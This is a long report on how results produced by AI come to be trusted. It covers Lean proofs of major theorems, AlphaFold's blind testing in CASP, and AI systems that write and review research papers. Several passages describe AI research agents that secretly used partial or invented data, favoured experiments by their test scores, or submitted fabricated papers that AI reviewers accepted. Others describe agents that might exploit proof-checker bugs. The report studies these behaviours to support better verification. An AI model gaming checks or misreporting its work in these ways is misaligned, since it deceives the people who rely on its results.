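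For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was very small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib 16 months before the proof appeared. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and the people who wrote it could not have adjusted it to suit a proof that didn't yet exist.

Axiom's proof of the classification is less secure in this respect, because Axiom had to write the first Lean definitions of many groups on the list. Buzzard counted about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library and had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

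That evidence is stronger than it sounds, but it only catches definitions that are too narrow, not ones that are too loose. If a faulty definition had left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. Letting in groups that don't belong would have made the theorem easier to prove, and the kernel would have accepted the proof. Somebody still needs to read the 5,600 lines, which is manageable for a few specialists, unlike reading the other 43 million.

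Sometimes the formal theorem isn't meant to be the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

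### Checking the kernel

The kernel itself may have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that AI models became very good at finding them this year. Several turned up within a short time, in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof instead of finding a real one. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

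The usual precaution is to run several checkers, on the assumption that they won't all have the same bug. A public collection now contains 36 of them. But like the two Higgs detectors, the checkers are only partly independent, because they all follow Lean's logic. If the logic were faulty, they might all accept the same false proof.

Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker that has a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities used it on the Riemann hypothesis, along with a second verified checker. The guarantee assumes that standard set theory is sound, as does nearly all of modern mathematics.

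### A Yang–Mills theorem that was a bit too weak

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for half a century without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. When OpenAI produced such a proof in Lean, five theoretical and mathematical physicists formed a committee, chaired by David Gross, to review it.

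Mathlib had no vetted definition of quantum Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to judge whether OpenAI's formal theorem was about the right thing. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing OpenAI's definitions and statements with the standard ones. By 25 November they had found the original formal theorem "a bit too weak" to show that OpenAI had constructed Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed those too. They also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relies on.

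No kernel would have caught the first problem, because the weaker theorem was true and its proof was valid. Catching it took people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, and only a few people know both that and the necessary mathematics.

The committee kept the proof files private while it worked, which caused considerable controversy. Anyone could download Alpöge's proof on the first day, and dozens of people did. The committee argues that its experience shows the value of a short delay, since OpenAI's first formal theorem fell short of what it had announced. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why outsiders could not have looked for the same weakness during that time. Douglas and colleagues accept that a group shouldn't set such a policy for itself, and they have now released the rest of the material they hold.

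### The step no kernel can check

Guaranteed safe AI relies on the same division of labour: people need to understand only the program that checks the proof. The Riemann hypothesis is an excellent example. An AI helped to write an argument that nobody has read, and mathematicians were right to accept it within a day.

But a safety theorem would have a different form from a theorem about prime numbers. It would look something like this:

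if *A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ, then P(harm) ≤ 1 in a million

The *A*s are the claims that make up the world model, such as how quickly a car stops on a wet road. The kernel checks only that the conclusion follows from them. Alpöge's theorem depends on three general axioms, while a theorem about a self-driving car would depend on thousands of claims about tyres, weather and pedestrians. Lean could list them all, which would help critics, but someone would have to test cars on wet roads to find out whether the claim about stopping is true.

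A successful proof is also weaker evidence for a world model than for a mathematical definition. Axiom's definitions gained some support from the proof because leaving a group off the list would have made the theorem false. But leaving something out of a world model usually makes safety easier to prove. A road model that omits cyclists has fewer collisions to rule out, so an AI system that writes both the model and the proof could prove safety more easily with the worse model.

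The Yang–Mills case falls between pure mathematics and a model of the world. The committee could judge whether OpenAI's theorem was about the theory physicists use, because that is a question about definitions. Whether the strong force behaves as the theory predicts is a separate question, and physicists believe it does because of experiments, including those in Hamburg that found signs of the force-carrying particles in 1979. The new proof adds almost nothing to that experimental evidence.

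## How AlphaFold was accepted through blind prediction

Nobody can read AlphaFold as a theory of proteins. Its designers at Google DeepMind built in some knowledge of geometry and evolution, but most of what it has learned is spread through a neural network. Biologists accepted its results because it predicted protein shapes that hardly anyone had seen, in a contest that made cheating very difficult. AlphaFold is probably the best precedent for relying on a machine-learned model.

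### The protein-folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, and what it does depends largely on its shape. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape takes months or years of laboratory work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the shapes of about 100,000 proteins are known, compared with billions of sequences.

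The sequence determines the shape, so in principle a computer could compute the shape from the sequence. Simulating the forces between the atoms proved too slow, even for proteins of moderate size. Comparing related proteins from many species is faster and gives clues about which parts touch, because if two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to go with a mutation in the other. AlphaFold 2 takes in a protein's sequence and those of its relatives, and outputs a position for every atom except the hydrogens. It learned to do this mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that experimenters have solved.

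### How the contest works

Around 1990, several groups reported impressive successes at predicting protein structures. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recall that some of these were probably "postdiction", because the predictors already knew the answer. To rule this out, John Moult and other scientists started a contest in 1994 called Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which takes place every two years.

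CASP's organisers ask experimenters for proteins whose unpublished structures they have just solved or expect to solve soon, and release only the sequences. Teams then have about three weeks to submit their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Once the experimental structures are available, independent assessors compare them with the predictions. The assessors know the teams only by number, and CASP bars them from competing in the part of the contest they judge. Teams that don't describe their methods can't speak at the conference where participants discuss the results.

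CASP's blinding is stricter than that at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists could have looked at the hidden data. CASP's entrants have no access to the experimental structures, some of which haven't been determined when they submit their predictions.

The main score is the GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures how far each amino acid is from where it should be. The distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. If P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 Å of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, then

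GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

A prediction with 60% of its amino acids within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å would score about 84. Lupas and colleagues explain that a score around 20 is little better than random, while 50 means the overall layout is right. Above 80, most of the details are right too, and above 95, the prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

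For a long time, the contest's results were mostly failures. The New York Times summed up the second round as "Proteins 1, Computer 0", and progress largely stalled between 2002 and 2016. Because so many methods had failed in it, the contest was a good test of whether a new one worked.

### The result in 2020

AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4. The table compares it with the best of the other 145 entries, using figures from Jumper et al. and Lupas et al.

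| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Median error in the protein's backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Error across all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
| GDT_TS on the hardest proteins | Usually above 80 | Below 60 |

A carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide, so AlphaFold 2 typically put the backbone within an atom's width of where experimenters found it.

The results were so good that one assessor said the team had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, suggested a test using a protein from a heat-loving microbe. They had held X-ray data on it for almost ten years but had been unable to work out its structure, so nobody could have leaked the answer to DeepMind. To interpret the data, they needed a very good initial guess at the protein's shape. AlphaFold 2's prediction was good enough for them to solve the structure readily. The other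 teams' predictions had roughly the right layout but too many local errors to be useful.

A large contest may contain few independent predictions. For the same protein, 12 of the 20 highest-ranking groups submitted the output of a single public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, in some cases with small changes. Treating their agreement as confirmation would have been the same mistake climate scientists made when they counted related models as separate ones.

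The experimental structures also contain errors, and some of AlphaFold 2's predictions helped to find them. For several proteins, experimenters had used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures molecules in solution. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes two whose raw data fitted the AlphaFold 2 prediction at least as well as the experimenters' structure. In another case, the prediction led to a revised structure. But the experimenters' structure fitted better for a third protein, which was unusually mobile.

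### A score for its own errors

AlphaFold 2 also estimates how far each part of a prediction is likely to be wrong. Its confidence score, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. It predicts how well the distances to nearby amino acids will match the experimental structure. Jumper and colleagues compared the score with the real accuracy of 10,795 protein chains that became public after AlphaFold 2's training data ended. The line that fitted best was

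actual accuracy = 0.997 × confidence − 1.17

Predictions with a confidence of 90 therefore had an average accuracy of about 89. The correlation was strong, at 0.76, but the accuracy of an individual prediction could still be well above or below its confidence score.

Outside methods have struggled to improve on AlphaFold's own confidence scores. In CASP's 2024 round, a project called MassiveFold generated about 8,000 models of each protein, and teams had to pick the most accurate ones. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues report in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) that models picked by AlphaFold 2's own confidence were typically about 0.02 less accurate, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the best available. Models picked by the best independent methods were about 0.05 less accurate.

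AI systems in general can't be expected to do this. AlphaFold 2 learned both to predict structures and to estimate its errors from the same archive of experimentally determined structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents, which had no such training, on the same kind of problem. They predicted structures reasonably well if they could consult databases, but were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

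### Proteins without a single shape

Some proteins, and long stretches of many others, are disordered, meaning they never settle into one shape. AlphaFold 2 still outputs a position for every atom in them, so a reader needs the confidence score to know not to take those positions literally. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* provides full-length predictions for 98.5% of human proteins, and its authors expected low confidence in disordered regions. A low score is a useful warning, but it doesn't describe the range of shapes the region takes.

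In the 2024 contest, teams were asked to predict that range directly. One target was a flexible link of just six amino acids between two parts of a bacterial protein. Teams could submit up to 1,000 shapes for it and say how often each occurs. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data. Another ten targets were molecules that switch between distinct shapes. The assessors counted five partial successes, and only one of them gave a previously unknown shape with high accuracy.

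The contest's other results were similarly uneven:

- Teams got the overall fold of every single protein right, as *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports, and their predictions were probably about as close to the experimental structures as the experiments' own errors allow.
- More than 30% of the complexes of several proteins were very difficult, and each team solved only about a quarter of those, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.
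- For RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, nearly all predictions were poor unless a similar structure was already known.

*AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, did slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, but the advantage disappeared when AlphaFold 2 was given many more attempts.

For 2026 the organisers concentrated on problems that deep learning hadn't solved. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) lists antibodies bound to their targets, RNA, and molecules with several shapes among its main categories. The results came out at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including antibody complexes, by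 running several prediction programs and choosing among their outputs. It gives rankings rather than scores, so it doesn't show how close the winning predictions were to the real structures.

### A drug in a site that no longer fits

AlphaFold 3 and several similar systems predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. Most drugs are ligands, so these "co-folding" models are important to pharmaceutical companies. On PoseBusters, a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of ligands within 2 Å of the correct position, compared with 38% for an older deep-learning method.

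In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested how ruining a protein's binding site affected the models' predictions. They started with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy. They replaced the 11 amino acids that touch the ATP and gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often the ATP would stay in the site.

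| Change to the site | ATP stays bound, in simulation | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All found the right position |
| Side chains removed | 42% | All kept the ATP in much the same position |
| Filled with bulky, water-repelling side chains | 0% | Two left the ATP fully in the site; two moved it but kept it close |
| Each amino acid swapped for a very different one | 0% | All kept the ATP in the site |

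Removing the side chains is a weak test, because the simulations suggest that ATP would often still bind. The other two changes are stronger tests. In some predictions, atoms of the protein and the ATP overlapped, which is physically impossible. The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, but three of the four models made the same kind of mistake with a protein and drug that were not in the data.

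Masters and colleagues then repeated the changes on 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3 alone. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, it placed 78% of the ligands within 2 Å of their true position in the unaltered proteins. After the changes, it still placed between 42% and 52% within 2 Å of that position. So it responded to many of the changes, but a high confidence score no longer meant that a prediction was physically plausible.

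The likely reason is that these models look up related proteins before predicting a structure. Changing 11 amino acids leaves the rest of the chain intact, so the search finds the same relatives and the model works from nearly the same information. This probably also makes it hard to predict the effects of mutations in general, although several teams in the 2022 contest correctly predicted a case in which one mutation makes proteins exchange parts.

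Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, found the same weakness without altering any proteins. They collected 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoff of four leading models and sorted them by how closely each resembled something in the training data. All four models did much worse on the unfamiliar complexes. Boltz-2, a newer model trained on more than 25,000 additional structures, was no better at generalising. For familiar complexes, copying the ligand's position from the most similar training example did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3. About 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters resemble the training data fairly closely, which helps explain the high scores on that benchmark.

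Other tests have gone better for the models. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested three of them on 489 new structures of a single protein. AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand's centre within 2.5 Å of the correct position for 92% of the ligands, Boltz-2 for 91% and Chai-1 for 90%, compared with 80% for a conventional physics-based program. The study also compared the positions of the atoms and concluded that co-folding can accurately reproduce how ligands bind even when they are unlike those in the training data. But Škrinjar and colleagues, whose complexes came from many proteins rather than one, found that the models usually locate the site but often misplace an unfamiliar molecule inside it.

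"Memorisation" is too simple a description of what these models do. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, developed a way to explore the full range of shapes that Boltz-2 can produce, including very rare ones. Ordinary sampling would take about a million attempts to find a shape with a one-in-a-million probability. The shapes changed in physically reasonable ways, but Boltz-2 was biased towards structures like those in its training data. It appears to have learned some physics and memorised some answers, and we can't tell from a high score on familiar complexes which of the two produced it.

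### What blind testing needs

CASP works because experimenters keep determining new structures. In 2024, 56 research groups in 15 countries supplied 101 targets, and none of them needed to know anything about machine learning. Where experiments are scarce, both the models and the tests are worse. The Protein Data Bank added only 116 structures of RNA alone that year. Even when there are many new structures, few may be useful as tests, because most new complexes resemble old ones. Škrinjar and colleagues found fewer and fewer unfamiliar complexes to test with as the models' training data grew.

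It also helps that everyone can agree on what counts as a good prediction. The GDT_TS measure dates from the contest's third round, long before AlphaFold existed, so nobody could have chosen it to favor DeepMind. But the measure has to fit the purpose. A drug designer needs to know both where a ligand binds and how strongly. In 2024, teams often predicted ligand positions well but were poor at predicting binding strength, and giving them the correct structures didn't help.

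Finally, mistakes do little harm. Teams submitted more than 128,000 predictions in 2024, and a bad one wasted some computer time and perhaps embarrassed the team. The field could therefore continue through 26 years of mostly wrong answers before it had a method that worked.

### Events that nobody can test on

Parts of a safety model meet all of these conditions. Engineers can measure how far a car takes to stop on a wet road as often as they like, and compare each result with a prediction made beforehand. A black-box model that passed thousands of such tests, on many roads and in all weather, would deserve to be relied on as biologists rely on AlphaFold, even if no one understood it.

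These conditions don't hold for the events that matter most to safety. A model that screens orders for synthetic DNA has to identify which sequences could start a pandemic, and no responsible laboratory would make the worst ones to test its predictions. Large blackouts are rare and happen in different circumstances, and the rarer an event is, the more trials it takes to show that a model estimates its probability correctly. A climate intervention might allow only one trial, with no way to reverse it. Agreeing on a measure is also harder, because people will dispute how much harm an ecosystem has suffered more than they dispute the position of a carbon atom.

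Modellers have some substitutes for blind prediction. They can test a model against past disasters, but they already know how those turned out, so this is the postdiction that CASP was set up to prevent. They can test the parts of a model separately, such as how a single power line fails, but this would miss errors in how the parts interact. Or they can use another model to supply the answers, as Masters and colleagues did with their simulations. That was reasonable because experiments have tested the physics behind those simulations in many other settings, whereas the assumptions behind a simulated pandemic or economy have been tested much less.

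An AI system might also propose actions unlike anything in the tests. The altered binding sites were unlike the test cases in this way, and the models failed on them despite excellent scores on ordinary cases. AI weather models have similarly underestimated record heat. A verifier that relied on such a model would be least reliable when the system it was checking did something new.

Lupas and colleagues dismiss as semantics the objection that solving the folding problem requires understanding it. They are right about what CASP tested in 2020. Biologists didn't need to understand AlphaFold 2 to rely on its structures of single, well-folded proteins, because they had tested it on many proteins of that kind and its confidence score flagged most of the doubtful predictions. Understanding becomes necessary when a case differs from everything in the tests. A chemist who knows why ATP fits a binding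 site can tell that it won't fit once the site is packed with bulky side chains, even without having seen that protein before.

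## What happens when AI writes both the papers and the reviews

Biologists could test AlphaFold's predictions against real proteins. AI systems now also write whole research papers, and most papers are never tested that way. Instead, a few reviewers read the manuscript and decide whether they believe it, and AI models now write many of the reviews too. AI research has therefore become an early trial of an arrangement that guaranteed safe AI might need for its world models, in which AI systems build the theory and supply much of the criticism.

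### From an idea to a manuscript

The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with several universities, automates the whole research process. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how it produces papers on machine learning, where nearly all experiments run on a computer.

A person supplies a general topic. A language model proposes research ideas, each with a reason for pursuing it and a plan for testing it, and the system drops those that are too close to published work. It then writes code and runs experiments in four stages. It gets a basic version working, adjusts the settings, carries out the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see which ones matter. At each stage it tries many variants of the code and carries the best one into the next. It keeps notes on the experiments and uses them to fill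 in a blank conference template section by section. It finds citations through twenty rounds of literature search.

In the last step, a language model writes five reviews of the paper, following the guidelines of the AI conference NeurIPS, and then acts as the chair and accepts or rejects it. Yamada and colleagues compared the model's decisions with the real ones at ICLR, another leading AI conference. They took their human benchmark from a 2021 experiment that measured how much NeurIPS reviewers agreed with one another.

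| | Human reviewers | Automated reviewer, on papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | 66% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 17% | 52% |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 52% | 17% |

Human reviewers and the automated reviewer are equally accurate overall, but they make opposite mistakes. Human reviewers turn away many papers that other reviewers would accept, while the automated reviewer accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected. A conference can tolerate either mistake, but when a world model will control a power grid, accepting a bad model is much worse than rejecting a good one. The designers could presumably make the automated reviewer stricter, but it would then reject more good papers.

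### One paper out of three

The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 to test how human reviewers would judge them. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was about the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had failed. The organisers agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that AI had written some of the 43 submissions, but not which ones.

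One paper scored 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The other two papers fell short of the threshold. The team withdrew the higher-scoring paper, as it had planned to do whatever the outcome, because the field had no agreed standards for publishing such work.

Yamada and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this result. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and they judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. People edited nothing, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage. The system's common faults included naive ideas, code that implemented the idea incorrectly, and inaccurate citations. The accepted paper reported a negative result, which suited this workshop.

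Some of these concessions are already out of date. The papers improved as the underlying language models did, and the best AI work in theoretical computer science is now much stronger. In August, Feige (2026) wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI and good enough for the field's major conferences was becoming more common.

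But the workshop test measured whether reviewers would accept a paper, not whether its findings were true. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises Beel and colleagues' independent evaluation of The AI Scientist. Five of the system's 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven papers it completed contained incorrect or invented numbers.

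### Faults that the finished paper hides

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for subtler faults in The AI Scientist and a similar system, Agent Laboratory. They invented a problem so that the underlying models could not have seen it on the internet. The systems had to develop a method for sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles".

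One experiment tested whether the systems would cheat by training on the test data. Luo and colleagues secretly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system cheated this way, but in four of 20 runs The AI Scientist reported scores of 97% or more, which a reader would have taken as a great success. It had often used only part of the data or made up its own dataset, and its paper sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and didn't disclose it in either.

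The systems also chose their benchmarks badly. They had to pick four of 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty. When The AI Scientist could see how well earlier methods had scored, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system picked a measure of success to flatter its results, although the order in which the measures were listed affected the choice.

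The most serious fault was selective reporting. Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose a method using training and validation data, and to use the test data only once, for the final score. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five completed experiments to choose from. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A sound procedure would have ignored the test scores and made the same choices as before.

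| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

This is p-hacking, the practice behind many of psychology's false findings. Nobody had to intend it, because the part of each system that scores experiments had access to the test results and favoured good ones. An automated system can also quickly try a great many alternative analyses, each of which a psychologist had to run by hand.

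Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor could catch these faults. For each of the four kinds of fault, they assembled 200 examples, half faulty, and planted some of the faults themselves. An auditor that saw only the finished paper was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. One that also had the code and the logs of the whole process was right 74% of the time, but it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects as faulty. Liu and colleagues quote higher figures, 53.7% and 81.5%, from a 2026 version of the study.

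Psychology's reviewers were in much the same position as the first auditor, because they never saw the analyses that researchers had tried and dropped. Software that does research can record every attempt, so a journal could demand the full record, as Luo and colleagues recommend, and check for selective reporting more thoroughly than it could with human authors. But the check depends on the quality of the logs, and Luo and colleagues accept that some misconduct might never appear in them.

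### Fabricated papers and AI reviewers

The systems in that study ran experiments, but *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI reviewers would judge papers with no experiments behind them. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote papers on AI topics with invented data and figures, in six versions that presented the results differently. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed them.

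The team set the pass mark by having the same reviewers score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. With a strict mark of 7 out of 10, the share of papers that passed came closest to the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%. The team estimated that a real paper meeting a looser mark of 6.67 would have at least an even chance of human acceptance.

The reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers at the strict threshold, depending on the version, and between 49% and 82% at the looser one. The widely quoted 82% is the acceptance rate for the most successful version at the looser threshold. But even the least successful version passed the strict threshold about as often as genuine submissions get into the conference.

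At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern about 31% to 52% of the papers, depending on the version, but the reviewers often gave good scores anyway. For example, o3 gave an accepting score to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged. The written criticism evidently had little influence on the score.

Telling the reviewers to look for fabrication made things worse in one respect. On a mixed set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, they raised concerns about 86%, up from 57%, but they also accepted 44% at the strict mark, up from 28%. When the models were asked only to detect fabrication, not to write a review, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. Jiang and colleagues recommend rejecting any flagged paper unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag. That is a sensible rule, but a detector that flags so many real papers would send nearly every paper to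 the senior reviewers.

No people reviewed the same papers, so the experiment can't show that human reviewers would have done better. Journals published Diederik Stapel's invented data for years despite human review. The three AI reviewers date from early 2025 and could not run code or search the literature. Newer models that can do both may well be harder to fool.

A conference might hope to solve the problem by adding more AI reviewers. Jiang and colleagues prove that averaging does make decisions more consistent. Suppose *n* reviewers score a paper independently on a scale with range *r*, and each one's score has a variance of *σ*². If the paper's expected score is a distance *d* from the pass mark, then

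P(wrong decision) ≤ exp(−*nd*² ÷ (2*σ*² + ⅔*rd*))

If reviewers score papers from 1 to 10 with a variance of 1, and a paper is one point from the pass mark, the bound on the probability of a wrong decision falls from 69% for three reviewers to about 2% for 30. But a decision counts as wrong here only if it differs from what the reviewers would decide on average, without random variation. If they are all inclined to believe an invented result, 30 of them will accept it more reliably than three. The formula doesn't account for correlated error, which is the kind that matters most when the reviewers are similar models.

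### Cheap papers and hurried reviews

AI reviewing is already common. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) cites a report in Nature that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference. *ARA* (Riehl, Marin et al., 2026) cites surveys in which about 19% of reviewers said they used AI in 2025 and more than half did in 2026. The survey figures may include people who only used AI to edit their prose. A review written entirely by AI may still be good, but it leaves the conference with one fewer human judgment than the organizers believe they have.

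Ma explains that producing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept a lot of bad research from reaching reviewers. AI has made papers much easier to write but hasn't made them easier to check to the same degree, which puts pressure on reviewers. Ma doubts that better AI will be enough to fix this, because careless authors and companies that sell fake papers can go on using whatever produces something plausible with the least effort and money.

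As a remedy, Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions so that reviewers can check it piece by piece. Only a prototype exists so far. The idea resembles Dalrymple's plan for experts to approve a world model in small patches, and in both plans nobody checks the whole.

Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how cheap papers and hurried reviews could reinforce each other. Authors either explore uncertain questions or write whatever is most likely to get in. Reviewers either check a paper carefully or go by superficial signs of quality. Let *x* be the share of authors who write for acceptance and *y* the share of reviews that are superficial. Then

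author's gain from writing for acceptance = *α* + *βy*

reviewer's gain from a superficial review = *γ* + *κx*

Suppose, for illustration, that *α* = −2, *β* = 5, *γ* = −3 and *κ* = 5. Authors then do better by writing for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are superficial. Reviewers do better by reviewing superficially once more than 60% of authors write for acceptance, because those authors submit so many papers that careful checking takes too long. The community moves towards careful work on both sides when both shares are below these thresholds, and away from it when both are above. Above them, neither side gains by changing alone, so a small reform may achieve nothing, while a large one could have a lasting effect even if it is temporary.

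Nobody has measured these quantities for a real conference, so we can't use the model to tell which side of the thresholds any conference is on. Its most useful lesson is that a conference in trouble may look healthy. ICLR 2026 handled 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews, but such counts would be about the same whether or not the reviewers were careful.

### Where AI criticism has helped

AI criticism can also be useful. Riehl and colleagues cite studies in which AI comments on papers overlapped substantially with human reviewers' comments, and authors often found the two about equally helpful.

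Their own system, ARA, estimates whether anyone could repeat a study from its written description. It draws a diagram that links the paper's data and assumptions to its methods, experiments and results. One score, *R*c, rates whether each part has enough detail for someone to repeat it. Another, *R*s, rates how well the parts connect, so a figure that no experiment appears to have produced costs the paper points. The overall score is

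*R* = √(*R*c × *R*s)

A paper that scores 0.9 for detail but 0.4 for connections gets 0.6 overall, slightly less than the simple average, so good detail can't fully make up for a muddled workflow. Riehl and colleagues tried ARA on 213 articles from ReScience C, a journal that publishes attempts to repeat computational research. They report an accuracy of 61% on three benchmarks.

That is too low to accept or reject papers on, but it could save people time by pointing out missing details before they begin a replication. ARA runs no code and reads only the paper, so it can't verify that the experiments took place. A fabricated study with a complete, orderly description might do very well.

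The most impressive evidence comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists across theoretical physics. One problem is to find the width of the disturbances that develop when a fluid flows over a flat plate. A world expert could typically solve one of the problems in about a day or less, but physicists from neighbouring specialities would need considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 without human help, for less than $3 each on average.

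Astra's score was lower at first because the organisers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected these, Astra's answers to those problems all turned out to be right.

Astra did each calculation afresh, without being asked to criticise anything. This is closer to replication than to peer review, and the physicists could see from its disagreement where to look. Referees rarely have time for this sort of check. It could be valuable for a world model, which will contain many calculations that somebody ought to repeat.

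Rechecking answers only when the expert and the AI disagree would not catch a mistake they both made. Some of the physicists had used AI to help solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Models from different companies also made the same mistakes as each other. In a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model GLM both used formulas that hold only in five dimensions. When the organisers turned off web search, three models working on the same problem calculated lengths instead of the areas they needed. The weaker models could not have corrected Astra, the strongest one, because none of them solved the one problem it got wrong.

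Chandra and colleagues also graded only final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), another theoretical physics benchmark, starts from the premise that a correct number doesn't show that an argument is valid, and that evaluators must also examine the assumptions behind the formulas. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a well-defined calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and worked out which questions to study with it. They found current agents much weaker at that earlier work.

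### A conference that asks authors to explain their papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 in response to AI. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that authors can now make progress on an important open problem without understanding the problem, its field, or why anyone cares about it. The programme committee expected too many papers to discuss properly, and a larger number of mediocre ones from people unfamiliar with the field's standards. It also worried about talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

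After what it calls intense debates, the committee of 99 adopted these rules as an experiment:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, which STOC previously kept from reviewers, so that they stand behind their work and the committee can avoid conflicts of interest more easily.
- Every submission is public. This discourages half-finished drafts, and reviewers can put a paper into an AI model without breaching confidentiality.
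- An author must record a video explaining the work.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but must disclose how. The reviewers remain responsible for their judgments.

STOC also requires every listed author to be human.

The video is the most unusual of these requirements. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors overcame. AI may help with the slides, but a human author must give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

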